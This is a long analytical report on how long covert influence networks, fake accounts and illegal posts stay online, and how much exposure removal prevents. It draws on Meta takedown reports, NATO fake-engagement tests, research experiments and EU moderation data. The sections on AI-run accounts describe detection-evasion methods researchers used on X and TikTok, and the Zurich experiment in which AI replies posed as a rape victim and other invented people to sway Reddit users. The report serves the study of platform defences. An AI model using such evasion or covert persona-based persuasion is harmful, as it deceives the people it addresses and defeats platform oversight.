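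Researchers could estimate start dates from other sources. The threat indicators Meta published in May 2025 include domains and account names but no dates. Outsiders can look up a domain's registration date, although that may be long before the campaign began. Meta's Influence Operations Research Archive would be a better source, because it gives vetted researchers access to public posts from networks Meta has removed. The earliest archived posts would give rough start dates for many of the 28 networks.

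None of this shows that AI helps networks survive. Meta mentions AI in two of the four networks it dated, including the one that lasted the shortest time. Some networks also lasted for years before generative AI. The Iranian operation called Endless Mayfly began in 2013, and Facebook first removed part of it in 2018. Meta has since connected one of Endless Mayfly's original operators to websites aimed at the 2024 US election.

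### Doppelganger

When Meta exposed Doppelganger in 2022, it linked the campaign to the Social Design Agency, a Russian IT and public relations company. By late 2024 the operators had settled on what Meta calls brute force. They submitted large numbers of crude advertisements, each a picture with a little text over it, aimed mainly at Germany, France and Israel. The advertisements didn't link to anything, and the operators didn't try to build a following. Elsewhere online, they kept replacing their many imitation websites.

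Meta's claim to block most of these advertisements before anyone sees them is plausible for such a repetitive campaign, but the company doesn't publish how many the operators submitted or how many got through.

Meta does not explain why the campaign paused for more than a month in early 2026. The Hungarian advertisements that followed in March used the same methods and accused the opposition Tisza party of shady deals with Brussels. Meta detected them before Hungarians voted on 12 April, so the detection delay was six weeks at most. In late May the operators resumed targeting France and Germany, but not Israel.

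Meanwhile, the organisations behind Doppelganger were starting smaller campaigns that looked less alike. One network linked to the Social Design Agency had 10 Facebook accounts, seven Pages and four Instagram accounts. It promoted invented news brands such as "Pulse Media UA" and sent readers to its own websites through a chain of redirects, a method Meta had seen Doppelganger use in 2023 and 2024.

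ANO Dialog, an organisation that Moscow's city government founded in 2019, ran two more campaigns. One supported the party of the Russian-Armenian billionaire Samvel Karapetyan before Armenia's June 2026 election. The other mixed propaganda with opinion polling in Moldova, the United States and elsewhere. Its operators asked leading questions, then advertised the answers as if they were proper statistics. In the US, they placed a flattering article about Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of Russia's president, on a pay-to-play news site and surveyed Americans about whether they liked him. Meta connects ANO Dialog with Doppelganger partly because both used the same contractor.

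Meta thinks its own pressure forced the operators to diversify. That makes sense if their advertisements were hardly ever getting through. But Meta is judging its own work, and the operators needed new material anyway because they had new elections to influence. Meta gives no dates for the smaller campaigns, so we can't tell whether they stayed online longer than the advertisements.

### Old accounts in new campaigns

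The Russian operators who prepared Facebook Pages months before Hungary's election, then renamed them, ran a separate network of only six Facebook accounts and four Pages, which posed as Hungarian and Ukrainian media. After renaming the Pages, they spent about $1,400 on ads that they failed to declare as political. The ads promoted AI-generated stories from fake news sites, and most of the stories attacked Tisza.

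Meta acted before the election, when the Pages were months old but the campaign may have been running for only weeks or even days. Several Pages changing their names at the same moment is a behavioural signal a platform could watch for, although Meta doesn't say how it detected this network.

Google also removed five Russian-linked Hungarian YouTube channels in January and four in March. The March channels supported the Hungarian government. Google does not name the channels, so we cannot tell whether the same people ran them, or use one company's dates to fill gaps in the other's.

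The 575,000 dormant Facebook accounts in Pakistan, which someone had created in bursts with a script, are a much larger example of the gap between age and activity. An account that posts nothing and has few or no friends shows none of the usual behavioural signals. Meta relied instead on oddities at registration and on the names, which were supposed to be Hindi but included unpronounceable strings, roughly equivalent to "SSSSS KKKKK".

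The Pakistani fake accounts existed for as long as the seller had stored them, but they never posted for a campaign, so their lifespan counted from the first campaign post is zero. Mixing the two measures would make any average misleading. The 12 networks that Meta removed for coordinated inauthentic behavior in the same report had only 1,713 Facebook and Instagram accounts in total, so a survival curve that included the Pakistani accounts would mostly describe accounts that nobody ever saw.

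The removal still had some value. Meta acted under its fraud rules and thinks the accounts were meant for scammers, but influence operators buy accounts too. Meta suspects that one group makes such accounts and another uses them, although it can't rule out a single operator.

Stored accounts can also survive a platform's introduction of stricter registration rules. According to Zhang, X's Nikita Bier said that the 5 to 10 million accounts he attributed to the Chinese government "were registered before I locked down signup".

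### The Iranian network that Meta caught young

Meta describes another Iranian operation as "caught in its infancy". In the last quarter of 2025, the company removed 294 Instagram accounts, eight Facebook accounts and two Pages, most of them aimed at Americans.

The network had a small group of "creators", each with a detailed backstory and several AI-generated photos. One posed as an American political scientist with a PhD, another as an Albanian satirical cartoonist. A larger group of simpler "amplifiers" liked, shared and commented on the creators' posts. The creators often reshared posts by real pro-Palestinian figures and tagged those figures, probably to get reposted. Although the operators used clean devices and hid their location, Meta's investigators found enough shared patterns to connect the accounts and trace them to Iran.

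The operation was new on Meta's platforms, but Meta believes it began on X in 2024, with dozens of accounts posing as Americans and sharing one another's posts. It was therefore at least nine months old, and possibly nearly two years old, when Meta acted. An earlier, smaller effort was aimed at Iraq. Meta doesn't say when the first Instagram account appeared.

By "early", Meta seems to mean before a network has found a real audience, rather than soon after it was created. It also said it caught the Romanian network in the table before the operators could build an audience, but by then they had spent about $177,000 on advertising, more than any other network in the four reports.

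After the removal, the Iranian operators quickly tried to return to Instagram, but with much less care. They stopped writing original posts and building elaborate characters, and their active new accounts did almost nothing but comment. Some joined conversations about protests inside Iran. Others posed as Americans and stayed mostly silent, probably in reserve. Automated systems caught some of the new accounts, and Meta's staff removed the rest.

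This is decent evidence that a takedown hurts the operators, since they lost their best personas and replaced them with worse ones. But a takedown doesn't always keep their later operations small. Meta exposed Ruposters, a Moscow news aggregator, in August 2024. A new Ruposters operation began in early 2025 and had 221 accounts and Pages by the time Meta removed it 6 to 12 months later.

### Minutes for most accounts, years for a few

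These lifetimes seem inconsistent with the common claim that platforms block most fake accounts within minutes. Recent company statements are less specific about speed. Meta says it removes hundreds of millions of fake accounts every quarter, usually before users report them. TikTok says it proactively removed more than 98% of videos violating its integrity and authenticity rules in the second half of 2025.

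Neither figure measures how long a network stayed online before removal. A removal counts as proactive even if the platform's own investigators took three years to find the network, as long as nobody reported it first.

Still, the claim about minutes could be true, because covert networks make up a tiny share of the fake accounts that Meta removes. Even if "hundreds of millions" means only 200 million a quarter, the 1,713 accounts in the 12 networks are about one in 230,000 of those removed in half a year. All of them could have stayed online for years without visibly changing the percentage that Meta removes within minutes.

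The covert networks that investigators find are unusual because automatic filters have already missed them. Meta's main detection system looks for patterns such as bursts of friend requests, odd posting activity and coordination between accounts, so it is suited to catching accounts that someone mass-produces and uses immediately. Operators who give each persona a history and its own device are trying to avoid those patterns.

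A platform can remove some accounts in a network quickly and others slowly. Automated systems detected many of the fake accounts in the Chinese network that Meta removed in early 2025, but Meta needed an internal investigation to remove the whole operation. The operators also ran an account farm, so they could replace the accounts they lost. Automated systems had also disabled some accounts in the Romanian network before the investigation began.

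A few long-lived accounts can make up a large share of the time that fake accounts spend online. Suppose that 400 million fake accounts last ten minutes each and 1,713 last a year. The 1,713 would be less than 0.001% of the accounts but would contribute about 18% of the total time online.

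## What happens when researchers plant fake activity and wait?

Platforms now remove more planted fake activity than they used to, but they still miss a lot. In the largest test of this kind, in autumn 2025, seven platforms removed on average about half of the fake accounts within five weeks. On six of the seven, more than half of the fake likes, comments and other engagement was still online after four weeks.

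Because the researchers plant the activity themselves, they know when it began and can count what the platforms missed. But they don't know how old the purchased accounts are, so they can measure only how long an account lasts after they use it. Its total lifetime may be much longer.

### 126 posts and 30,011 fake accounts

Between September and November 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues registered 28 fake accounts for the NATO centre, four on each platform, and published 126 non-political posts. They then ordered likes, comments, shares, views and followers for those posts from ten commercial sellers. The orders cost €252. (The same figure also appears as the cost of a separate test with advertisements, so the total may have been about twice that.)

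The sellers delivered about 99,000 likes, comments, shares and views, and the researchers identified 30,011 accounts behind the engagement. They tracked the engagement for four weeks and checked the accounts after five. The table shows the results alongside those of earlier rounds.

| Platform | Fake engagement left after four weeks, 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | Fake accounts removed after five weeks, 2025 |
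|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 74% | 83% | 82% | 62% | 43% | 82% |
| YouTube | 97% | 92% | 90% | 79% | 56% | 55% |
| VKontakte | – | 100% | 100% | 99% | 70% | 96% |
| Facebook | 97% | 99% | 99% | 93% | 79% | 39% |
| TikTok | 100% | 85% | 97% | 100% | 68% or 83% | 4% |
| Instagram | 92% | 96% | 100% | 99% | 84% | 22% |
| Bluesky | – | – | – | – | 100% | 55% |

The researchers give two figures for TikTok in 2025, 68.13% in their table and 83.13% in their text. In the text, they also group TikTok with Instagram among the weaker performers. This fits the higher figure better, since 68% would put TikTok ahead of both Facebook and VKontakte, but the published results don't establish which figure is right.

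The average share of accounts removed was 50.4%, up from 13% in 2024. (In the 2024 edition, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues put that year's average at 15%.) These averages give every platform equal weight, so VKontakte, which went from removing 2% of the accounts to 96%, accounts for much of the increase. Without VKontakte and Bluesky, which was new to the test, the average for the other five platforms still more than doubled, from somewhere between 15% and 18% to 40%.

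Some of the improvement may come from changes in the test. The 2024 round used only 44 posts, six sellers and €58, and the researchers suspected it was too small to be noticed. The 2025 round bought about four times as much engagement, which was probably easier to spot. The extra week before the account check would also have raised the removal figures a little. But X had already removed half of the fake accounts in the smaller test, so small scale does not fully explain why the other platforms did so badly that year.

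### Deleting the account but keeping the likes

Deleting a fake account doesn't always remove its engagement. VKontakte deleted nearly all the accounts, yet 70% of the fake engagement remained. Bluesky deleted more than half of the accounts but none of the engagement, so the test posts there still showed the same inflated numbers a month after the order arrived.

TikTok seems to have done the reverse, removing between 17% and 32% of the engagement but only 4% of the accounts. It may have removed fake likes and views without banning the accounts behind them, which would leave those accounts available to the next customer.

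The 28 accounts that published the posts lasted longer than many of the accounts that boosted them. Two months after the experiment began, Bluesky removed all four publishing accounts on its platform and X removed two of the four on its own, both for inauthentic behaviour. The researchers mention no such removals on the other five platforms.

In the 2025 round, sellers delivered an average of about 76.5% of each order within 72 hours, down from 96% in 2024. Orders arrived fastest on TikTok and Instagram and slowest on VKontakte. The NATO centre treats slow delivery as a sign that a platform is blocking or removing fakes as they come in. That is plausible for VKontakte, given how many accounts it deleted, but sellers might also slow down on purpose to look less suspicious. The 2025 round also used more sellers than the one before, which could affect the comparison.

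The researchers also used delivery speed to compare AI-generated posts with posts made by hand. Engagement reached the AI-generated posts more slowly on Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte, and faster on X and Instagram. The researchers suggest that the first three platforms may be better at catching manipulation of AI-generated content. The evidence is weak because there were only 18 posts per platform on average, about nine of each kind, so the differences could easily be due to chance or to the sellers.

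The platforms differed much more in how they handled fake comments on advertisements. After 72 hours, TikTok had let through none of the purchased comments, Facebook less than 1%, YouTube 21% and X about 25%. On Instagram, the sellers delivered 340% of what the researchers had paid for. Since Meta blocks such comments on Facebook, it could presumably block them on Instagram too.

### What the results imply about lifetimes

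With a constant removal rate, the share S still online after t days gives the mean lifetime:

τ = −t / ln S

On X, 43.41% of the fake engagement was left after 28 days, which gives a mean lifetime of about 34 days. On Instagram, 84.03% was left, for a mean lifetime of about 161 days. TikTok's mean lifetime is either 73 or 152 days, depending on which of its two figures is right. Nothing disappeared on Bluesky, so the formula gives an infinite lifetime.

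These numbers are only a rough guide. The Instagram estimate of more than five months is mostly extrapolated from four weeks of data. We also can't tell from a single measurement whether a platform removes fakes steadily or makes most of its removals in the first few days.

The second possibility seems more likely, at least for X and VKontakte. After the five-week check, the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts to each platform and looked again five days later. X had deleted 82% of the fake accounts in the first five weeks. At a constant rate, it would have deleted 22% of the remaining accounts in the next five days even if nobody reported them, but it deleted 2.5% of the reported ones. VKontakte would have deleted 37% at its own earlier rate, but it deleted 2%.

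Both platforms seem to have caught most of the accounts they could, then nearly stopped. The surviving accounts probably differed in some way the filters could not detect. If so, accounts on these platforms last longer on average than the formula's estimate.

### Do user reports help?

Facebook removed nearly a quarter of the accounts reported to it, the highest share of any platform, and Bluesky ranked second. These results were better than in 2024, when platforms removed between 0% and 6% within five days.

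Facebook is the one platform where reports look clearly useful. Judging by its earlier removals, about 7% of the remaining accounts would have disappeared in five days anyway, so the reports may have more than tripled the removal rate. It's hard to say how many of the removals the reports caused, because the test didn't follow a similar group of accounts that nobody reported.

The low figures for X and VKontakte don't prove that those companies ignore reports. They had already deleted the easy cases by the time the researchers reported accounts, so the remaining ones presumably looked fairly genuine. X has also done much better in the past. In the 2022 round, only 11.3% of the accounts that the centre reported on X were later still active, compared with 82% to 95% on YouTube and TikTok.

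Contacting TikTok directly worked better than using the report button, but only for the sample of manipulated posts that the researchers shared. The fake activity on those posts disappeared, while similar activity on the remaining posts stayed up. TikTok could evidently recognise the fakes once someone pointed them out, so most of the takedown latency in this case was detection delay. The company apparently did not use the sample to find the rest, even though the same researchers had ordered the same kind of fake activity for all the posts.

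### Commercial bots are an easier target

These tests cover only the bottom end of the market, where commercial bots boost non-political posts with no covert state network behind them. A platform that removes 82% of purchased bots in five weeks might remove a much smaller share of carefully built state-run personas in that time.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that the accounts that boosted the test posts also worked for other customers, mostly promoting cryptocurrency scams and advertising. But bots on Facebook, X, YouTube and TikTok also promoted content praising China's military, and some on VKontakte spread a post fantasising about the "liberation" of Alaska. Instagram was the only platform where the researchers found no political content among the bots' other work. We can't tell from this who paid for the promotion, but political customers may be buying from the same stock of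 accounts that the test measured.

Newer fake accounts may also be harder to catch than the ones the centre bought. Cyabra, a company that analysed bots for the NATO report, compared older spam bots with accounts from 2024 and 2025. The older bots mostly interacted with each other, while the newer accounts use AI to write comments that suit a particular discussion and place them under posts by journalists and influencers, where real people are already reading. Researchers can learn little about these newer accounts from a test with purchased likes.

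### Accounts run by AI

A few researchers have put AI-run accounts on live platforms. For *Social Media Bot Policies* (2024), Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues, led from the University of Notre Dame, opened accounts by hand on eight platforms and used software to log in and publish material made with OpenAI's models. They then checked the posts for signs of enforcement between 10 June and 31 July 2024.

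Meta suspended the first three accounts on both Facebook and Instagram as fakes. The Instagram suspensions also blocked access to Threads, because Threads accounts depend on Instagram ones. The fourth attempt worked on all three platforms, although Threads required a phone number first. The researchers think logging in several times in a row led Meta to detect the earlier accounts. X, TikTok, LinkedIn, Reddit and Mastodon took no action, even though the accounts broke X's rules on automation and Mastodon's rule that bots must identify themselves.

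Radivojevic and colleagues conclude that all eight platforms failed to detect and prevent their bots. That seems harsh on Meta, which caught six of the eight accounts on Facebook and Instagram. The conclusion also rests on very mild behaviour. For ethical reasons, the bots never interacted with anyone, and nearly all they published was the word "test", which looks the same whether a person or an AI model wrote it. On Reddit, the bot posted in a private forum that the researchers had created, where it broke no rules. The experiment shows that a quiet automated account can survive for several weeks, but it doesn't show whether a busy one can.

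Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) describe a larger deployment in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. Between 5 and 28 November 2024, they ran 1,120 accounts on X to study what its algorithm recommends to different people. GPT-4o played 14 invented Americans with different politics and backgrounds, and chose whether to like each post in the feed, follow its author, read the replies or move on. The accounts never posted anything.

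To avoid detection, the researchers paused between actions as a person would, gave each account an internet address that matched its supposed location, and created the accounts at different times. X still locked some accounts until the owner confirmed an email address, so the team wrote software to do this automatically. The locks interrupted the browsing, but they are not much of an obstacle to a determined operator, who could automate the confirmation too.

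*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) describes significant problems with bans during early trials. The researchers tried different browser, location and language settings and checked them against bot-detection tools. They then apparently lost only one account during the study itself, which they quickly replaced. Covert operators can learn from bans in the same way, because an immediate block shows them which account setup to change.

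### The secret experiment on Reddit

In the most realistic and most controversial test, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView from November 2024 to March 2025. The forum has nearly four million members, who post opinions and invite others to argue against them, and it bans undisclosed AI content.

The researchers' own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the system worked. For some posts, an AI model guessed the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. AI models then drafted 16 replies, another model chose one through a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked it for harmful content. The account posted the reply after a random delay, typically around 15 minutes. This process was slower and more expensive than full automation, but it probably made the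 accounts look more human.

*Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the team started with 34 accounts, and Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks. A shadow-banned user can still read the forum, but nobody else sees what they post. The other 13 accounts kept posting, together making about 10 to 15 comments a day in a forum that gets about 7,000.

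Those 13 accounts were still active on 26 April 2025, when the forum's moderators revealed the experiment and listed them in a post, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). By then they had lasted five to six months, assuming they all started in November. Two days later, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reported that all of them were suspended.

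The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March, 40 days before the public announcement (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026, *How Far Did They Go?*). The moderators say they waited so that the university could answer their complaint. They had not yet asked Reddit to remove the accounts, so it would be unfair to count those 40 days as Reddit's response delay. Reddit seems to have acted within two days of the announcement.

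A constant removal rate fits badly here too. Losing 21 of 34 accounts in two weeks implies a mean lifetime of about 15 days, and at that rate almost certainly none would have been left after five months. But 13 accounts survived the first two weeks, and Reddit apparently didn't catch any of them afterwards. We don't know what the filters detected in the accounts they removed, and it may have had nothing to do with AI.

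Reddit banned 21 of the experiment's 34 accounts, possibly one at a time and without realising that they belonged together. That would reconcile its two statements about the experiment. A spokesperson said that the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. But its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said that Reddit did not know about the experiment until after it had ended, as 404 Media reported in *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Had Reddit connected the accounts, it might have found the other 13.

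The researchers say no user ever raised concerns that AI had written the comments, although some could have suspected it and kept quiet. Many of the comments relied on invented life stories. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% made first-person claims to an identity, such as a profession or a traumatic experience.

Much of the ethical objection was to those identities. One account posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Nobody had agreed to take part, and the moderators say they would have refused if asked. They also say the researchers switched from the arguments their ethics committee had approved to personalised ones without consulting it again. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever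 seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about lasting damage to the forum, since its members can no longer be sure they are arguing with people.

The researchers replied that people had to be unaware of the AI for the test to be realistic, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The university at first defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal, but gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Its ethics committee had earlier advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The researchers eventually decided not to publish.

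The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone. That method works for studying persuasion but not removal, because a downloaded copy has no filters or moderators. Researchers who want to know how long AI accounts last have to put some on a live platform, but they could do so with the platform's consent and without posing as rape survivors.

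## How much exposure does each day of delay allow?

Most posts get the bulk of their views within a day or two, so removing one after a week prevents very little exposure. But an account keeps publishing, so each day it stays online adds roughly the same number of views, however old the account is.

### How quickly posts collect their views

Twitter began showing view counts on every tweet in December 2022. Within weeks, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, used these counts to measure how long a tweet takes to get half of its views. They checked about 5,000 tweets a thousand times over 11 hours, then once more after 24 hours. The median half-life was 79.5 minutes and the mean was 131.6 minutes. In a larger sample, views came in fastest 72 seconds after posting, on average.

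These half-lives count only the first day's views. Pfeffer and his co-authors think this hardly matters, because about 95% of tweets get no relevant number of views after 24 hours. Their counts are a little less clear-cut, since views of about a third of tweets grew by more than 10% over the next two days.

The typical tweet is also a poor guide to successful propaganda, because almost nobody sees it. The median tweet in the larger sample had seven views after half an hour. Posts that spread seem to last longer. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) puts the half-life of misleading posts on X at 5.75 hours, based on reposts over 36 hours. Similarly, in *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (2024), half of all retweets came in the first five hours and 80% within 16.

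Video may last longer still, though estimates differ widely. Sargsyan, Dutta and Pfeffer (2025), in *Half-life of Youtube News Videos*, found that news videos took about seven hours on average to reach half of their first-day views. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, cite a half-life of 8.8 days for YouTube posts in general. News videos lose viewers faster than most videos, and the first estimate can't exceed 24 hours because it counts only first-day views.

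### The share of views that removal prevents

Let m be the average time between a post's publication and a view. If the flow of views fades exponentially, a share exp(−t/m) of them is still to come at time t. If the platform removes posts at a constant rate, with mean lifetime τ, the chance that a post is still online at time t is exp(−t/τ). A view that would have come at time t happens only if the post is still there, so

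share of views that happen = ∫₀^∞ (1/m) exp(−t/m) exp(−t/τ) dt = τ/(m + τ)

and the rest never happen:

share of views prevented = m/(m + τ)

With m = 1 day and τ = 1 day, removal prevents half of the views. With τ = 31 days, it prevents 1/32, or about 3%. The exposure added by each extra day falls quickly. Raising the mean lifetime from zero to one day allows half of the post's potential views. Going from one day to two allows another 17%, and going from 30 days to 31 adds only 0.1 percentage points.

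The table shows the share of views prevented for three kinds of post. For an exponential curve, m is the half-life divided by ln 2, so a half-life of 79.5 minutes gives an m of about 1.9 hours.

| Mean lifetime before removal (τ) | Typical tweet (m = 1.9 hours) | Misleading post on X (m = 8.3 hours) | Slower post (m = 1 day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 66% | 89% | 96% |
| 1 day | 7% | 26% | 50% |
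| 6 days | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| 31 days | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |

Views don't fade exponentially, because part of the audience arrives almost at once and the rest over days, so it is hard to choose a single m. Northeastern University's *Facebook's content moderation 'happens too late,' says new Northeastern research* (2025) gives two figures for news and entertainment pages on Facebook. The median post took three hours to get half of its engagement (likes, comments and shares), which implies an m of about four hours. But only 83.5% of engagement came within the first 48 hours, which implies an m of about 27 hours. An m of one day is near the top of this range, so for Facebook it probably makes removal look more useful than it is.

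The shape of the removal curve matters even more. In the earlier example of a leaky filter, 90% of posts last one day on average and the rest last 291 days, for an overall mean of 30 days. Using that mean and an m of one day, the formula gives about 3% of views prevented. Calculating the two groups separately gives 45%, if all posts are equally popular. Almost all the benefit comes from posts the platform removes quickly, so mean lifetime is a poor guide to exposure unless we also know how many posts disappear in the first few hours.

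### Half a million removal decisions

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to give reasons when they remove or restrict content. The EU collects these statements in a public database, and each one includes the dates of the post and of the platform's action. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used the database to measure how long illegal content stayed online.

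The researchers fitted an exponential survival curve to each platform's delays, using the about 513,000 decisions from 2024 in which a platform explicitly gave illegality as its reason.

| Platform | Decisions | Fitted mean delay (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days |

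The table is not a fair ranking of the platforms because they were removing very different things. About 92% of the YouTube decisions concerned copyright, with a fitted delay of 276 days. Delays for hate speech were similar, at 12 days for YouTube and 10 for TikTok, but for privacy violations they were 2,362 days for YouTube and 8 for TikTok.

Truong and his co-authors then simulated how such delays affect exposure. Their model, SimSoM, had 10,006 users, whose follower links came from the densely connected core of a real Twitter network. Each user followed about 180 others on average. At every step a user could write a post, share one from their feed or do nothing, and users preferred to share posts that were appealing, recent and popular. About 1% of new posts were illegal. The software randomly selected illegal posts, at a rate set by τ, and deleted them from every feed.

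The researchers ran the simulation 70 times without removals and 70 times for each removal setting, with mean delays ranging from two hours to 739 days. They compared prevalence (the share of illegal posts in people's feeds), impressions and reach.

When the mean delay was under nine hours, removal cut impressions, reach and prevalence by about 95% to 100%. With a one-day mean delay, impressions and reach fell by only about 60%. The reduction in prevalence shrank a little less at short delays, but was almost nothing by 46 days. Delays on TikTok and Facebook are between nine hours and 46 days. Those on Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube are longer than 46 days, a range in which removal made no significant difference to prevalence.

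The results for short delays are probably too optimistic, because the model appears to use steps of a whole day and so can't represent an audience that arrives within 80 minutes. The formulas express τ in days and allow one chance of removal per step, and the users' activity rates are daily. If each step is a day, the model would delete 93% of illegal posts at the first opportunity when the mean delay is nine hours, and 63% when it is one day. Those percentages are suspiciously close to the reported reductions.

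*If It Looks Like a User* (Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues, 2026), which also used SimSoM, provides similar evidence. It calibrated its own version of the model to Italian tweets about vaccines. The median delay between a post and its first reshare was 4.9 hours in the simulation, compared with about six minutes in the real data. If posts spread too slowly in a simulation, removal has more time to work than it would on a real platform. This doesn't affect the conclusion about long delays, which the simple formula also supports.

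### Most of the delay seems to come before anyone complains

The platforms' transparency reports seem to contradict these delays. According to Truong and colleagues, most platforms reported a median of less than 24 hours between notice and action in 2024. In national reports for Germany and Austria in 2022, platforms said they removed 80% of illegal content within 24 hours of notice.

Both sets of figures can be right, because the transparency reports measure time from the notice and the database measures it from publication. If Facebook typically acts within a day of a notice, and illegal posts last 31 days on average, then most of those 31 days must be detection delay.

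This is a reasonable inference, but the data can't confirm it. The database doesn't record when a platform detected a post or received a complaint, so Truong's team want the EU to require that date. The transparency reports don't separate illegal content from other violations, and a minority of cases could take months even when the median is less than a day.

If the inference is right, faster responses alone would achieve little. When a post has to survive first a detection delay and then a response delay, both random and exponential, the share of views prevented is the product of two terms:

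m/(m + detection delay) × m/(m + response delay)

where both delays are averages. With m = 1 day, a detection delay of 30 days and a response delay of one day, removal prevents 1.6% of views. An instant response would raise this to 3.2%. Cutting the detection delay to one day, with the response delay unchanged, would raise it to 25%. This is also a limit on legal deadlines that start at the notice.

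### Illegal posts are not influence networks

None of these delays measures how long covert campaigns last. Most of the decisions concern copyright, and platforms usually remove influence networks for breaking their own rules, such as Meta's rule against coordinated inauthentic behaviour. More than 99% of the decisions in the EU database cite the platform's terms of service instead of the law, and the audit excludes all of these.

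A false persona is probably harder to spot than a pirated film, because a moderator can't recognise it from one post. This may be why TikTok's fitted delays were longest for fraud (54 days) and threats to national security (47 days), where judging a post often depends on knowing who is behind it. Most other categories had fitted delays of ten days or less. But fraud and national security are just two categories on one platform, and other explanations are possible.

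Truong's team excluded X entirely because its data showed suspicious patterns. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), a study of moderation around the 2024 European elections, illustrates the problem. X's entries put the delay between publication and moderation at exactly zero, which can't be true of a platform that left the Evin network online for months. The best public source on takedown delays therefore has no useful data on the platform that hosted several of the campaigns described so far.

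The exponential fit understates the longest delays, as Truong and his co-authors acknowledge. This matters little for a single post, because one that lasts 400 days gets hardly any more views than one that lasts 40. A bigger problem is that the database, like the lists of removed networks discussed earlier, leaves out anything nobody noticed.

The simulation also leaves out recommended posts from accounts that a user doesn't follow. Most of what people see on TikTok comes from these recommendations, so a model built on Twitter follower links may describe TikTok badly even if the six-day delay is correct.

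### What happened to posts that Facebook removed

Two studies of Facebook followed real posts until they disappeared, rather than using a simulation. They found that removal prevented between a fifth and a third of the engagement the posts would otherwise have had.

In *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) studied about two million Facebook posts by 2,551 US news publishers from around the time of the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. The posts came from a dataset that another team had collected by checking Facebook every day. Facebook's research tool dropped deleted posts, so anyone who started collecting after the riot would have missed them.

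Goldstein's team used the usual growth in engagement with posts that stayed up on the same page to estimate how much engagement each removed post missed. In the three weeks before 4 January, 3,843 posts disappeared, with a median lifetime of 21 hours and a mean of 23.7 hours. Removal prevented 21.2% of their expected engagement. The simple formula gives the same result if m is about six hours, which is well within the range of measured half-lives. The simulation found a 60% reduction in impressions at a similar delay, almost three times the reduction in engagement that Goldstein's team estimated.

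Only 61 of the removed posts had gone viral, but they drew 44.8% of all engagement with removed posts. Facebook also took slightly longer to remove them, with a median of 24 hours. In the hour before its typical removal time, a viral post gained an average of 1,583 likes, comments and shares, compared with 7.5 for an ordinary post. Removing a viral post an hour earlier would therefore have prevented about 200 times as much engagement.

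On 12 January, the day after Facebook announced stricter rules on "Stop the Steal" content, it began removing many older posts. The removals that came more than 30 hours after publication prevented 0.6% of expected engagement. Facebook could truthfully have reported a large increase in removals that week, even though those posts had already received almost all the engagement they were going to get.

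*Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise in a calmer period with more frequent checks. According to Northeastern University, the researchers followed 2.6 million posts in English, Ukrainian and Russian from 17,504 pages in the summer of 2023, checking the English pages every six hours and the others every two. About 16,000 posts disappeared, and removal prevented 24% to 30% of the predicted engagement. Edelson described Facebook's feed algorithm as fast and its content moderation as slow.

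Neither study had view counts, so both relied on engagement. The data also didn't show whether Facebook or the page's owner had deleted a post, although Goldstein and colleagues think the pattern across publishers points to Facebook. Their daily checks could miss posts that lasted only a few hours, which would make removal look less effective than it was. Some posts also stayed up for most of a day after the last check, which makes removal look more effective than it was. More frequent checks in 2023 gave a similar result, which suggests that neither error was very large.

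Edelson says that most posts removed in 2023 were some kind of spam, which automated filters are fairly good at catching. Posts by a covert network that has escaped those filters probably stay up longer, so removal would prevent even less of their engagement.

This research is hard to repeat on covert campaigns. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) found that between 17.7% and 23.3% of posts became inaccessible within weeks, including some that had already reached large audiences. Meta's current research library can also take up to four days to include posts from new accounts. A post with an m of one day has had 98% of its views after four days.

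### When one post leads to another

Removing a post early can also prevent the reposts and replies it would have inspired, and the reposts that those would have inspired in turn. Schneider and Rizoiu modelled this with a self-exciting process, in which each event makes further events more likely. Suppose that each harmful post directly triggers n\* others on average, where n\* is less than 1. One post then leads to 1/(1 − n\*) posts in total, including itself. If the platform removes every harmful post after a time Δ, so that each triggers only n\*(Δ) others, the total falls to 1/(1 − n\*(Δ)). The reduction in harm is

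(n\* − n\*(Δ))/(1 − n\*(Δ))

The inputs are estimates from tweets posted with two hashtags in the second half of 2022. For #climatescam, the typical n\* was 0.75, so one post led to four in total. Removal after 24 hours would cut n\* to about 0.65 and the total to 2.8, a reduction of 29%. For #americafirst, n\* was only 0.44 and the reduction would be 13%. Late removal prevents a larger share of posts when content is more viral, because more of the chain of posts is still to come.

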